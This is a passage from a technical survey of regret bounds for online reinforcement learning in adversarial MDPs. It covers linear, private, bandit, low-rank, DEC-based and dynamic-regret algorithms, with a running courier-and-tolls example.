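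Multiplying the features by $\rho$ also multiplies the road's toll and all its transition probabilities by $\rho$. The missing probability can be read as the chance that the day ends at once, with no further tolls. Since losses are never negative, every policy's total loss in this *contracted MDP* is no higher than in the real one.

The coefficient $\rho$ also limits the bonuses. The bonus for $(s,a)$ is of order $\beta\rho(s,a)u(s,a)$, which stays small however large the uncertainty $u(s,a)$ is, because $\rho(s,a)$ falls exponentially as $u(s,a)$ grows. Each step backwards through the layers therefore adds at most 2 to the estimates, so they never exceed $2H$.

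Because the coefficients stay fixed within an epoch, the policy remains easy to describe. After $n$ episodes of the epoch it is

$$\pi_k(a \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(-\eta\,\rho(s,a)\big[\phi(s,a)\cdot W - n\beta u(s,a)\big]\Big),$$

where $W$ is the sum of the $n$ weight vectors. CFPO resets the policy to uniform at the start of each epoch, so only one matrix ever appears in this formula. Sherman and colleagues carry their policy through all the changes of the bonus matrix and use a bonus multiplier of order $d^{3/2}H$. CFPO needs only $dH$.

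The proof has to deal with an asymmetry. Along the agent's own route, the cost of shrinking is at most order $\beta_w^2u^2 + 1/K$ times the size of the values. The squares $u^2$ add up to only order $d\log K$ per step over all episodes, because visits reduce uncertainty. The comparator may prefer roads that the agent hardly uses, however, and there the shrinking could be severe. Cassel and Rosenberg avoid having to bound it. With $\bar V_k^{\pi^*}$ for the comparator's loss in the contracted MDP and $\hat V_k$ for the agent's estimate of its own loss,

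$$R_K \le \sum_{k=1}^K\big(V_k^{\pi_k} - \hat V_k\big) + \sum_{k=1}^K\big(\hat V_k - \bar V_k^{\pi^*}\big).$$

The inequality holds because contraction can only lower the loss assigned to the comparator. The first sum depends only on the agent's own trajectory. The second sum is at most the regret of the copies of Hedge run at each state, since the bonuses are at least as large as the regression errors.

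With high probability, the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{H^4d^3K} + \sqrt{H^5dK\log A},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of exploration, and the second comes from restarting Hedge in about $dH\log K$ epochs. Shrinking the features adds a term of order $H^4d^3$, which grows only logarithmically with $K$.

The theorem requires linear losses but allows an adaptive adversary. The two conditions are connected. Whatever loss vectors the adversary picks in response to the agent, they only change the vector $W$, and the cover already contains every $W$ up to a certain length. (What small regret is worth against an adversary that reacts is a separate question.)

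Dropping the warm-up also has a practical advantage. Suppose the courier chooses between two districts in the morning. For the first half of the day, every road in one district has a toll of 1 and every road in the other is free. The free district is at least as good whatever happens in the afternoon. A warm-up that ignores losses must still explore both districts thoroughly, whereas CFPO soon learns to avoid the expensive one.

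The first term matches the bound that Jin and co-authors proved for fixed losses in 2020. It is a factor of $\sqrt{Hd}$ above the lower bound $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, which newer algorithms for fixed losses attain by weighting observations according to their variance. In 2024, Cassel and Rosenberg noted that no one had yet extended such techniques to Hedge-like policy optimization, even for tabular MDPs. VOPO has since used variances to improve the tabular bound, but its proof relies on an estimated model whose transition probabilities are valid, which linear regression does not provide.

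### Private trips and private losses

Suppose now that a different courier drives each day and follows advice from a shared navigation service. The losses are each courier's ratings of the roads. Both the route and the ratings may reveal things the courier would rather keep private.

*Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (He, November 2026) gave the first regret bound for this problem. The privacy guarantee is *joint differential privacy*, which means that replacing a single courier's record with any other increases the probability of any outcome visible to everyone else by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, plus a small $\delta$. The advice given to that courier is exempt because it has to depend on the courier's own situation.

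The algorithm is a noisy version of OPPO+, which works in batches, so a trajectory affects at most $K/B$, or $\sqrt K/d^{3/2}$, released statistics per step. CFPO would seem the better starting point, but it revalues all past trajectories in every episode, so each one would affect up to $K$ released statistics.

The algorithm adds noise to three quantities:

- the matrix $\Lambda$, for which it stores noisy sums over blocks of episodes and reuses them, so that each trip affects at most $1+\log_2K$ blocks per step;
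- the regression targets, which need fresh noise in every batch because the value function has changed;
- the average loss vector of each batch, to which each courier contributes only once.

The largest regret term due to privacy comes from the regression targets. The algorithm spreads the privacy budget over about $\sqrt K$ releases, which requires noise of order $K^{1/4}/\varepsilon$. To keep the regression stable, it raises the regularization $\lambda$ in proportion to the noise. Regularization adds regret of order $\sqrt{\lambda K}$, which gives a term of order $K^{5/8}$.

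If the loss vectors have $p$ entries and length at most $L$, the full bound is of order

$$H^2\Big(\sqrt{1+p/d^2}\,(dK)^{3/4} + d^{5/2}\sqrt K\Big) + \frac{H^{9/4}}{\sqrt\varepsilon}\Big((dK)^{5/8} + d^{5/4}\sqrt K\Big) + \frac{L}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{H^3K}{d^3}},$$

with high probability and up to logarithmic factors. The leading rate is the same as without privacy, and the added terms grow as $K^{5/8}$ and $\sqrt K$.

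The $K^{5/8}$ privacy term is lower-order, but it becomes negligible very slowly as $K$ grows. With $d = p = 4$, ten steps, 10,000 days and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is about a third larger than the leading term, ignoring constants and logarithms. Its ratio to the leading term shrinks only as $K^{-1/8}$, so it would need about $10^{13}$ days to fall to a tenth of that term.

The bound also holds when the losses react to the statistics that the algorithm has already published. The factor $\sqrt{1+p/d^2}$ appears because the proof includes the loss vectors of all batches in the cover. Linear losses are essential here because hiding one courier's ratings in a full table of losses would take noise proportional to $\sqrt{SA}$. It is an open question whether a private algorithm can handle arbitrary losses without any dependence on $S$.

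The literature survey in the same paper lists no full-information bound for linear MDPs better than Cassel and Rosenberg's, and no regret rate below $K^{3/4}$ for nonlinear losses. On that evidence, both are the best known as of late 2026.

### Bandit feedback

When the agent sees only the losses on its own path, it has to estimate the loss vectors as well as the transitions. Luo, Wei and Lee proved the first bound without extra assumptions in 2021, at a rate of $K^{14/15}$. At that rate, halving the average regret per episode takes about 33,000 times as many episodes, versus four times as many at $\sqrt K$. Two papers in 2023 improved the exponent to 8/9 and then 6/7. Later that year, Liu, Wei and Zimmert reached $K^{3/4}$ with an efficient algorithm, and $\sqrt K$ with one whose computation grows with the size of an exponentially large set of policies.

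In October 2026, Liu and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves the $\sqrt K$ rate. It needs even less information than bandit feedback provides. The learner sees the states it visits but only the total loss of each episode, not the loss at each step.

Each policy can be reduced to a point made up of its $dH$ expected features. The problem is then online linear optimization, except that the agent does not know which points are achievable, because that depends on the unknown transitions. The algorithm keeps a convex set that, with high probability, contains all the achievable points. In each episode it does the following.

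1. It computes the mean and spread of a continuous version of Hedge over this set, and from these it picks $2dH$ test points around the mean.
2. For each test point, it searches for a list of policies whose average features are close to the point. If the data show that the point is not achievable, it cuts off the part of the set that contains the point and returns to step 1.
3. Once every test point has a list, it picks a point and then a policy from that point's list at random, and plays the policy.
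4. It estimates all $dH$ loss coefficients from the single total and updates the weights, with a correction for the mismatch between the chosen point and what the policies achieve.

With four trunk roads and ten steps, there are 80 test points per day. The number of cuts is polynomial, which limits how many times the loop between the first two steps can repeat. For linear losses and an oblivious adversary, the expected regret is of order $d^5H^{9/2}\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors.

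Full information therefore no longer improves the rate in $K$ when the losses are linear, but it still makes a large difference to the other factors. The table shows how long the courier with four trunk roads must wait before each bound falls below the maximum possible loss, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Losses | Bound | Courier's wait in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
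| Zhong and Zhang | full | any | $d^{3/4}H^2K^{3/4} + d^{5/2}H^2\sqrt K$ | 1.9 million |
| Sherman and colleagues, as published | full | linear | $d^2H^{7/2}\sqrt K$ | 26 million |
| Cassel and Rosenberg | full | linear | $\sqrt{H^4d^3K} + \sqrt{H^5dK} + H^4d^3$ | 110,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | total loss only | linear | $d^5H^{9/2}\sqrt K$ | 10 trillion |

Even 110,000 days is about 300 years, and the constants in the theorem would make it far longer. Some of the gap between the last two rows probably exists because the bandit result is new and nobody has yet tried to reduce its powers of $d$ and $H$, rather than because learning from less feedback is harder. The guarantees also differ, since the bound for CFPO holds with high probability against an adaptive adversary, whereas the bandit bound holds on average against an oblivious one.

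Full information can remove the dependence of regret on the number of states $S$, which no algorithm can do from bandit feedback when the losses are arbitrary. Suppose that every road leads to a uniformly random junction (state) in the next layer, so that a single feature describes all the transitions, and that the tolls (losses) are arbitrary. A courier who sees only receipts for the tolls paid learns nothing about one junction from the tolls at another, and in a district of a million junctions will rarely see the same one twice, so the regret must grow with the number of junctions. A courier who gets the full list of tolls every evening can compare the roads at every junction without going there, and the bound of Zhong and Zhang does not depend on $S$.

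## Unknown features and general function classes

The algorithms for linear MDPs need the right features from the start. Suppose instead that the courier knows there are four trunk roads, but not which roads feed into which trunk road. The courier has 1,000 candidate models of the district, one of which is right. Each model lists the probabilities that each of the three million roads feeds into each trunk road, and the destinations of the trunk roads.

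This is an example of a *low-rank MDP*. The transition probabilities factorize into $\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi_h(s')$ as in a linear MDP, but the agent knows neither $\phi$ nor $\psi_h$. It knows only a class of $M$ candidate pairs that includes the true one. Without such a class, learning would be infeasible, because the features of three million roads consist of 12 million numbers, and a trip on one road would reveal nothing about the features of another. Regret bounds depend on $M$ only through $\ln M$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 candidates, so the class can be very large. In practice, the candidates might be different settings of a neural network. Choosing among them is called *representation learning*.

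### POLO

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave the first regret bound for this problem with changing losses, in *Learning Adversarial Low-rank Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition and Full-information Feedback*. Their algorithm, POLO (Policy Optimization for Low-rank MDPs), divides the episodes into epochs of length $L$. (The paper discounts future losses instead of fixing the number of steps. Here $H$ stands for the effective length of an episode.)

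1. At the start of an epoch, the agent selects the candidate that gives the highest probability to all the transitions recorded so far. It computes an exploration bonus from that candidate's features and resets its policy to uniform.
2. In each episode, the agent follows its policy up to a randomly chosen step. With probability $\xi$ it then takes two actions uniformly at random, and otherwise it takes them from its policy. It records both transitions.
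3. After the adversary reveals the loss function, the agent subtracts the bonus, evaluates its policy in the selected model and makes a Hedge update in every state.

The learner needs the random actions because a good fit guarantees only that the selected model is accurate on average over the recorded trips. The low-rank structure helps extend this accuracy to other policies, because $d$ numbers determine how likely a policy is to reach each state in the next layer. But the structure doesn't restrict which actions the policy takes in those states, so the data must include every action. Earlier algorithms for fixed losses took random actions in every episode, which makes their regret grow in proportion to $K$.

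Because the bonus uses estimated features, it cannot guarantee an optimistic estimate for every road, as it can in a linear MDP. Zhao and colleagues prove only that the comparator's estimated loss over a whole episode is at most slightly above its true loss. They therefore apply the value-difference identity inside the selected model, where the comparator's visit probabilities change whenever the model does. Keeping the model fixed for an epoch keeps those probabilities fixed, but Hedge has to restart with each new model.

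Up to logarithmic factors, the regret has three main parts:

- random actions cost $\xi HK$;
- restarting Hedge costs $H^2K/\sqrt L$;
- errors in the model cost $d^2AH^3\sqrt{KL}/\xi$.

Longer epochs mean fewer restarts but older models, and more random actions improve the models at a direct cost. With $L = K^{1/3}$ and $\xi = Hd\sqrt A\,K^{-1/6}$, the regret is of order

$$H^2 d\sqrt A\,K^{5/6}\ln(1+AMK^2).$$

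If $K \ge d^4A^2$, a different choice of $L$ and $\xi$ lowers the regret bound to $H^2(d^2A)^{1/3}K^{5/6}$, up to logarithmic factors. But for the courier, this bound falls below the maximum possible loss only after about 2.3 billion days.

### Why the number of actions matters

When the features are known, regret bounds contain the number of actions $A$ only inside a logarithm. Suppose a junction has 1,000 turnings that feed into four trunk roads. A courier who knows the features can judge all the turnings after trying a few that feed into different trunk roads. If the features are unknown, the candidate models may give different answers about which turning is good, and the courier can find out only by trying the turnings.

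Zhao and colleagues turn this into a lower bound of order

$$H\sqrt{dAK},$$

for $d \ge 8$, $A \ge d-3$ and $K \ge 2(d-4)A$. They construct about $dA$ environments that are hard to tell apart. In each one, the agent must go to one particular intermediate state and take one particular action there to have the best chance of reaching a low-loss state, where it stays. The task is equivalent to finding the best of about $dA$ unrelated options. A small class of candidates does not help, because these environments alone are enough for the lower bound. The losses never change, so the factor $\sqrt A$ comes entirely from not knowing the features.

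The gap between $K^{5/6}$ and $\sqrt K$ remained.

### Exploring first, then learning the policy

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2024) narrowed the gap in *Beating Adversarial Low-Rank MDPs with Unknown Transition and Bandit Feedback*. They attribute POLO's slow rate to exploring and running Hedge at the same time. POLO explores little in the early episodes, so Hedge receives inaccurate action-values.

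Their algorithm separates the two tasks. For on the order of $H^3d^2A(d^2+A)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the agent ignores the losses and explores, using a procedure that Cheng and co-authors published in 2023. It then fits a single model with accuracy $\varepsilon$ and never changes it again. In the remaining episodes it runs Hedge in every state, with action-values computed from this model and the revealed losses. There are no bonuses and no restarts. Against an oblivious adversary, the expected regret is of order

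$$H^3(d^2+A)K^{2/3},$$

up to logarithmic factors, which include $\ln M$.

The exponent comes from balancing two sources of regret. Exploration adds regret of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the remaining model error adds regret of order $\varepsilon K$ over the rest of the run. Choosing $\varepsilon$ of order $K^{-1/3}$ makes both of order $K^{2/3}$. The regret of Hedge grows only as $\sqrt K$. In linear MDPs, a warm-up phase was compatible with a $\sqrt K$ rate because the agent kept improving its estimates afterwards, whereas here the model does not improve after the exploration phase.

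For the courier, the better rate helps only after a long time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound falls below the maximum possible loss after 6.9 billion days and below POLO's improved bound after about 20 billion days.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

To reach $\sqrt K$ regret, an agent must gather information while following good policies. The *decision-estimation coefficient* (DEC), which Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin introduced in 2021, measures how far a problem's structure allows this.

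Consider a single episode, with losses scaled so that the total is at most 1. A model $m$ now consists of transition probabilities and a loss function, and $\mathcal M$ is the set of all possible models. The reference model $\bar m$, an average of models in $\mathcal M$, describes what the agent expects to observe. The agent chooses a probability distribution $p$ over policies, and an opponent then chooses the true model. The coefficient is

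$$\mathrm{DEC}_\gamma = \max_{\bar m}\,\min_p\,\max_{m\in\mathcal M}\; \mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}\Big[V_m(\pi) - \min_{\pi'}V_m(\pi') - \gamma\, D\big(m(\pi)\,\|\,\bar m(\pi)\big)\Big],$$

where $V_m(\pi)$ is the expected loss of $\pi$ in model $m$, and $m(\pi)$ is the distribution of everything the agent would observe.

The difference between the first two terms is the regret in this episode. The relative entropy $D$ measures information as how much the observations differ from what the agent expected. The number $\gamma$ is the amount of regret the agent will accept for one unit of information. If the coefficient is small, the agent never has to incur large regret while gaining little information.

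For example, suppose the courier's main route has a loss of 0.5, and a side route has a loss of 0.3 under one model and 0.7 under another. The courier considers the two models equally likely. A courier who always takes the main route may incur a regret of 0.2 every day and would never learn which model is correct. Taking the side route may also incur a regret of 0.2, but a single trip reveals the correct model and yields $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ units of information. At $\gamma = 0.5$, this information offsets up to 0.35 of regret, so the trip is worthwhile even if the loss turns out to be 0.7.

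When the losses are fixed and there are $M$ possible models, the total regret is at most

$$\gamma\ln M + K\cdot\mathrm{DEC}_\gamma .$$

The first term is limited because the agent can gain only a limited amount of information. The agent initially gives the true model probability $1/M$, and information can raise the logarithm of this probability from $-\ln M$ to at most 0. If the coefficient is at most $C/\gamma$, the best choice of $\gamma$ gives regret of at most $2\sqrt{CK\ln M}$.

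### Fixed transitions and changing losses

Earlier DEC bounds for adversarial environments allowed everything to change, including the transitions. The opponent could then average models with different transition probabilities, and the resulting complexity can be exponential in $H$. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments*, average only models that share the same transitions. If the set of possible loss functions is convex, it already contains the averaged losses, so averaging adds no new models and the DEC is the same as for fixed losses.

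However, the agent must now identify both the true transitions and the best policy in hindsight, which the model alone no longer determines. With $M$ candidate transition models and $N$ policies, the information term becomes $\gamma\ln(MN)$. For a million junctions with three roads from each, $\ln N$ is about 1.1 million.

Full information replaces $\ln N$ with $\ln A$, which is 1.1. The proof splits the task in two.

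In the first part, the courier keeps a separate policy for every candidate model. Each evening it uses the published tolls to compute that policy's action-values as if the candidate were true, then makes a Hedge update at every junction. The action-values are correct for the true candidate, so its policy has regret of at most order $H\sqrt{K\ln A}$ against the best fixed policy, by the value-difference identity. The updates require only the toll list and the candidate model, so the courier can make them correctly without driving this policy's routes.

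The remaining task is to do nearly as well as the true candidate's policy without knowing which candidate is true. The agent has computed all the candidates' policies before the day begins, so it no longer has to search for the best policy, only for the true model. This costs $\gamma\ln M + K\cdot\mathrm{DEC}_\gamma$. Together,

$$R_K \le H\Big(\frac{\ln A}{\eta} + \eta K\Big) + \gamma\ln M + K\cdot\mathrm{DEC}_\gamma .$$

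With bandit feedback the agent could not update policies it had not followed, and $\ln N$ would remain.

*An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2025) later obtained the same result with a single algorithm. For each state, the algorithm maintains a joint probability distribution over the true transitions and the best policy's action in that state. There are only $MA$ such combinations per state, so the regret bound does not include the logarithm of the number of policies.

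### Does this close the gap for low-rank MDPs?

*Decision Making in Hybrid Environments* gives low-rank MDPs with linear losses as an example with a regret rate of $\sqrt K$, but does not compute the coefficient. The $\sqrt K$ claim needs some support, because the paper's appendix places low-rank MDPs in a family for which a later paper lists only the weaker rate $K^{2/3}$.

The better rate relies on a different property of low-rank MDPs, called *coverability*. It means that there is a single distribution over state-action pairs such that no policy visits any pair with more than $dA$ times the probability the distribution gives it. The factor $d$ arises because $d$ numbers determine how likely a policy is to reach each state in a layer. One can therefore find $d$ policies such that no other policy visits any state more than $d$ times as often as these do on average. The factor $A$ accounts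 for the choice of action.

Suppose the agent draws a model according to its current beliefs and follows that model's best policy. By coverability, the best policies of the different models cannot all depend on entirely separate roads. An error that matters for one of them is therefore likely to show up when the agent follows another. Adapting the argument that Liu and colleagues use for a different class of MDPs gives a coefficient of order $dAH^2/\gamma$. For losses of up to 1 per step, the regret is then of order

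$$H^2\sqrt{dAK\ln M} + H^2\sqrt{K\ln A}.$$

Under full information, this argument holds even when losses are not linear. The regret bound is within a factor of about $H\sqrt{\ln M}$ of the lower bound. For the courier with 1,000 candidates, the regret bound falls below the maximum possible loss after about 10,000 days, ignoring constants, compared with billions of days for the two earlier algorithms.

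### Counting value functions instead of models

Two models can differ in many details and still predict the same losses for every policy. *Model-free* bounds depend on the number of candidate value functions, which can be much smaller than the number of models.

With fixed losses, each candidate can be a single table of optimal action-values. When the losses change, any policy might turn out to be the best one, so Liu and colleagues instead define a candidate as a function that takes a loss function and returns the action-values of a given policy. They also assume that a candidate's prediction error splits, at each step, into products of two vectors with $d$ entries, one of which depends only on the policy being evaluated. The number $d$ is called the *bilinear rank*.

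The agent tests a candidate by checking whether its predictions are consistent from one step to the next. It follows one policy for a whole batch of episodes so that chance variations average out. If there are $F$ candidates and $N$ policies, the regret under full information is of order

$$\sqrt{d\ln(FN)}\;K^{3/4}$$

when the agent's ordinary trips are enough for this test. If it must add exploratory actions, as in low-rank MDPs, the rate is $(d\ln(FN))^{1/3}K^{5/6}$. Both expressions omit factors of $H$, and the second also omits factors of $A$. The number of policies reappears here, so the bounds are useful on a large map only if the agent chooses from a limited set of policies.

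The later paper extends model-free bounds to bandit feedback, with rates of $K^{5/6}$ and $K^{13/15}$ for the same two cases, but it requires losses that are linear in known features. Liu and colleagues point out that if a low-rank MDP has unknown loss features, the logarithm in their bound grows polynomially with the number of candidate feature maps. Their earlier full-information bound has the same weakness. The 2024 two-phase algorithm avoids it because its bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of candidates.

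### Statistical bounds and usable algorithms

For unknown features, the methods with the best regret rate are not the ones that an agent can run efficiently.

| Method, with full information | Rate in $K$ | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| POLO | $K^{5/6}$ | efficient, given a routine for fitting models |
| Exploration first, then Hedge | $K^{2/3}$ | efficient, given a routine for fitting models |
| DEC over transition models | $\sqrt K$ for low-rank MDPs | no efficient algorithm known |
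| DEC over value functions | $K^{3/4}$ or $K^{5/6}$ | no efficient algorithm known |

The first two methods are *oracle-efficient*, meaning that they run in polynomial time if some routine can find the candidate that best fits the data. Zhao and colleagues note that finding that candidate is an ordinary supervised learning problem, which gradient descent can handle in practice, although it is not guaranteed to find the best one.

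The DEC algorithms must find the best distribution over all policies against the worst case over all models. Those that work with transition models solve this problem in every episode, and the full-information one that works with value functions solves a similar problem after every batch. The large district has $3^{1{,}000{,}000}$ deterministic policies. The version with a separate policy for each of the 1,000 candidates would also have to store three billion action probabilities. Liu and colleagues leave efficient versions to future work.

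The lower bound of Zhao and colleagues also grows as $\sqrt K$, so it does not rule out an efficient algorithm with that rate. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves this rate for linear MDPs, but only because the agent knows the features.

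## Bounds that depend on how much the losses or the best policy change

Every regret bound so far compares the agent with one policy that is fixed for the whole run. Suppose the first road out of every junction is free for 5,000 days and the other two have a toll of 1. The first and second roads then swap tolls for the remaining 5,000 days. Every fixed policy loses at least 50,000.

Running Hedge at every junction does well by this standard. With the learning rate used earlier, its total loss is about 51,400, so its regret is only about 1,400. But a courier who switched to the second road on day 5,001 would have lost nothing. About 47,700 of Hedge's loss falls in the second half, because the first road's total toll stays below the second road's until the last day, so Hedge keeps choosing the first road.

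### Competing with a changing policy

Dynamic regret compares the agent with a sequence of policies $\pi^c_1, \dots, \pi^c_K$, one for each episode:

$$\sum_{k=1}^K V_k^{\pi_k} - \sum_{k=1}^K V_k^{\pi^c_k}.$$

The sequence of policies may be chosen with full knowledge of all the losses. If all the policies are the same, the expression reduces to ordinary regret.

No algorithm can keep dynamic regret small for every loss sequence. Suppose a coin flip each morning decides whether the first or the second road is free at all junctions that day, and every other road has a toll of 1. Any courier then loses at least 5 a day on average, while a comparator that changes with the coin loses nothing. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits* (2026) gives the same reason why no algorithm can guarantee dynamic regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

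A useful bound must therefore depend on how much the comparator changes. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) traces the usual measure, the *path length*, to a 2003 paper by Zinkevich. For an MDP it is the total change in the comparator's occupancy measure:

$$\bar P = \sum_{k=2}^K \sum_{s,a} \big| q^{\pi^c_k}(s,a) - q^{\pi^c_{k-1}}(s,a) \big|.$$

Replacing all ten roads of a day's route adds 20 to $\bar P$. The path length is 20 for the comparator that switches once, on day 5,001, and about 100,000 for the one that follows the coin.

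Some papers instead define a path length $P$ by adding up the changes in the action probabilities, taking the largest change in each layer. *Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes* (Zhao, Li and Zhou, 2022) shows that $\bar P \le HP$. The factor $H$ arises because a different first turn can put the courier on different roads for the rest of the day.

To see how the path length limits what is achievable, divide the run into $m$ blocks and let the adversary set a fresh hard problem in each. Against the best fixed policy for a block, the regret is at least of order $H\sqrt{K/m}$, which gives $H\sqrt{mK}$ over all blocks. The comparator changes $m-1$ times, so its path length is at most about $2Hm$. Leaving out logarithms, the lower bound of Zhao and colleagues is accordingly of order

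$$\sqrt{HK(H + \bar P)}.$$

If $\bar P$ grows in proportion to $K$, so does this expression.

### Running several learning rates at once

Hedge and O-REPS react slowly to the swap because the probability of an unused road shrinks exponentially, and it takes equally long to recover. Zhao and colleagues modify O-REPS so that no entry in its table falls below $\alpha = 1/(HK)^2$, or one in ten billion for the courier. The dynamic regret is then at most

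$$\eta HK + \frac{1}{\eta}\Big( H \ln\frac{SA}{H} + \bar P \ln\frac{1}{\alpha} \Big).$$

Only the term with $\bar P$ is new. The O-REPS proof tracks the relative entropy between the comparator's table and the agent's, which jumps whenever the comparator changes. Because every entry is at least $\alpha$, each jump is at most the size of the change times $\ln(1/\alpha)$.

For the comparator that switches once, the best learning rate is about 0.07, more than four times the rate for a fixed comparator. The courier cannot know in advance which rate to use, and cannot find out along the way, because the bound covers every possible comparator and no observation shows which one matters. The usual remedy for an unknown $K$, guessing and restarting, therefore doesn't work here.

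Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, DO-REPS, solves this by running several copies of O-REPS at once, each with twice the learning rate of the one before. The courier needs ten copies, with rates from 0.016 to about 8. Every evening, each copy updates its own table from the published tolls. A separate Hedge then weights the copies by the losses their tables would have had, and the next morning the courier follows the policy of the weighted average table. Since the loss is linear in the table, the loss of this average table is exactly the weighted average of the losses the copies would have had.

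The Hedge on top has ten options, so it adds at most about 1,070 to the regret of the best copy. This brings the regret bound against the comparator that switches once to about 15,000. That comparator has zero loss, so the courier's total loss is also at most about 15,000, compared with 51,400 for Hedge at every junction. The two-layer design comes from Ader, a 2018 algorithm for online learning without states.

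In general, the dynamic regret of DO-REPS is of order

$$\sqrt{HK\big(H\ln(SA) + \bar P\ln(HK)\big)},$$

which matches the lower bound up to logarithms and requires no knowledge of $\bar P$. Without logarithms, competing with a comparator that replaces its whole route every 200 days costs about one toll unit a day.

### Changing comparators and unknown dynamics

Local updates become difficult when the courier must also learn where the roads lead, because the value-difference identity weights each state by how often the comparator visits it, and these weights now change whenever the comparator does.

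In 2023, Li, Zhao and Zhou, in *Dynamic Regret of Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs*, adapted POWERS to this problem. Their algorithm, POWERS-FixShare, mixes a small amount of uniform exploration into the policy at every state, which plays the same role as the minimum entry in DO-REPS. For $d \ge H$ its dynamic regret is of order

$$d\sqrt{H^3K} + H^2\sqrt{(K+P)(1+P)},$$

up to logarithms, but the agent must know $P$ beforehand to set its learning rate. The usual way round this fails. To combine copies with different rates, a Hedge at each junction would have to know how much that junction matters to the comparator, and this is unknown and changes over time. Li and colleagues instead let each state use whichever rate did best there in the previous episode. This adds $H$ times the expected number of changes of the best rate along the comparator's route, which can itself grow in proportion to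 $K$.

Optimizing over occupancy measures avoids the problem, because the loss of a whole occupancy measure is a single number. *Dynamic Regret of Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transition and Linear Function Approximation* (Li, Zhao and Zhou, 2024) runs the copies of DO-REPS over the enlarged polytope that UC-O-REPS uses. The regret is the sum of one part for learning the transitions and another for following the comparator, so a changing comparator doesn't make the transitions harder to learn. For linear mixture MDPs, however, the first part is of order $dHS\sqrt K$, which is useless with a million states. The factor $S$ appears because the proof adds up the errors in the visit frequencies of all states.

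OOPE, which Li and colleagues published later that year, removes this factor by comparing values instead of visit frequencies. After each episode, it computes an optimistic value for the policy it has just played, using a backward pass that chooses, for each road, the weights in the confidence set that give the lowest remaining loss. This value is at most the loss that the agent's table predicts. A variance-weighted regression like that of POWERS then bounds the gap between the optimistic value and the true loss, without involving $S$.

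| Setting and algorithm | Dynamic regret, up to logarithms | Must the agent know the path length? |
|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics, DO-REPS | $\sqrt{HK(H+\bar P)}$ | no |
| Unknown dynamics in a table, DO-REPS with confidence sets | $HS\sqrt{AK} + \sqrt{HK(H+\bar P)}$ | no |
| Linear mixture, POWERS-FixShare, $d \ge H$ | $d\sqrt{H^3K} + H^2\sqrt{(K+P)(1+P)}$ | yes |
| Linear mixture, OOPE, $d \ge H$ | $d\sqrt{H^3K} + \sqrt{HK(H+\bar P)}$ | no |

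A lower bound matches the rate in the last row under the same conditions on $d$, $H$ and $K$ as the lower bound for a fixed comparator, so no algorithm can improve that rate. In the tabular case, a gap of $\sqrt S$ remains between the upper and lower bounds.

When $d < H$, OOPE's bound has an extra term, $H^2\sqrt{dK}$. For the courier with four simulators, learning the transitions then accounts for about 32,600 of the bound, ignoring constants and logarithms. Allowing the comparator to switch once raises the other term only from 1,000 to about 1,700. Like HF-O²PS, OOPE is impractical on very large maps because its tables become too large.

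### Three measures of mild losses

A bound can also improve when the losses themselves are easier than the worst case. *Data-dependent* bounds replace $K$ with some measure of difficulty that the agent doesn't need to know in advance. Three are common:

- A *first-order* bound depends on $L^*$, the total loss of the best fixed policy.
- A *second-order* bound depends on how far the losses stray from some fixed baseline $\ell^*$. The measure is $F = \min_{\ell^*} \sum_k \sum_h \max_{(s,a)} |\ell_k(s,a) - \ell^*(s,a)|^2$, where the maximum is over the state-action pairs in layer $h$.
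- A *loss-path-length* bound depends on $W = \sum_k \sum_{s,a} |\ell_{k+1}(s,a) - \ell_k(s,a)|$, the total change in the losses from one episode to the next. This is different from the comparator's path length.

These measures can disagree widely about the same tolls:

| Tolls over 10,000 days | $L^*$ | $F$ | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One road per junction always free, the others 0 or 1 at random | 0 | 25,000 | 400,000 |
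| All tolls 0.5, except 0 or 1 at random on every hundredth day | about 50,000 | 250 | 12,000 |
| The swap after 5,000 days | 50,000 | 25,000 | 80 |

Under full information with known dynamics, a first-order bound follows almost at once from the O-REPS proof. The stability term there is at most $\eta$ times the sum of $q_k(s,a)\,\ell_k(s,a)^2$ over all episodes. Losses between 0 and 1 satisfy $\ell^2 \le \ell$, so this sum is no larger than the agent's own total loss, which is $L^* + R_K$. Rearranging and choosing the best learning rate gives regret of order

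$$\sqrt{H L^* \ln(SA/H)} + H\ln(SA/H).$$

If the best policy loses 0.1 a day, the courier's $L^*$ is 1,000 and the square root is about 160. In the worst case, $L^* = HK$ and the square root is about 1,600.

### Guessing the next loss

*Optimistic* updates exploit losses that are predictable rather than small. Before each episode, the agent makes a guess $m_k$ of the coming loss function and chooses its policy as if it had already seen that loss:

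$$q_k = \arg\min_{q \in \Delta}\Big\{ \Big\langle q,\ \sum_{j<k}\ell_j + m_k \Big\rangle + \text{regularizer}(q) \Big\}.$$

Once the true loss $\ell_k$ is revealed, it replaces the guess $m_k$ in the sum. The stability term then depends on the error $\ell_k - m_k$ instead of the whole loss. Good guesses let the agent use a high learning rate and adapt quickly, and the regret bound keeps its usual order even when the guesses are bad. Optimism here means trusting a prediction, which is different from the optimism that encourages exploration.

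Zhao and colleagues add such guesses to DO-REPS. Write $G = \sum_k \max_{s,a} |\ell_k(s,a) - m_k(s,a)|^2$ for the total squared error. The dynamic regret is of order

$$H\sqrt{(1+G)\big(\ln(SA) + P\ln(HK)\big)}.$$

(The published theorem has only $G$, which would imply zero regret whenever the guesses are perfect, but that cannot be guaranteed with a finite learning rate.) If the courier always guesses that tolls will be the same as yesterday's, the swap causes only one bad guess. Ignoring constants, the bound is then a few hundred, compared with about 15,000 without guesses.

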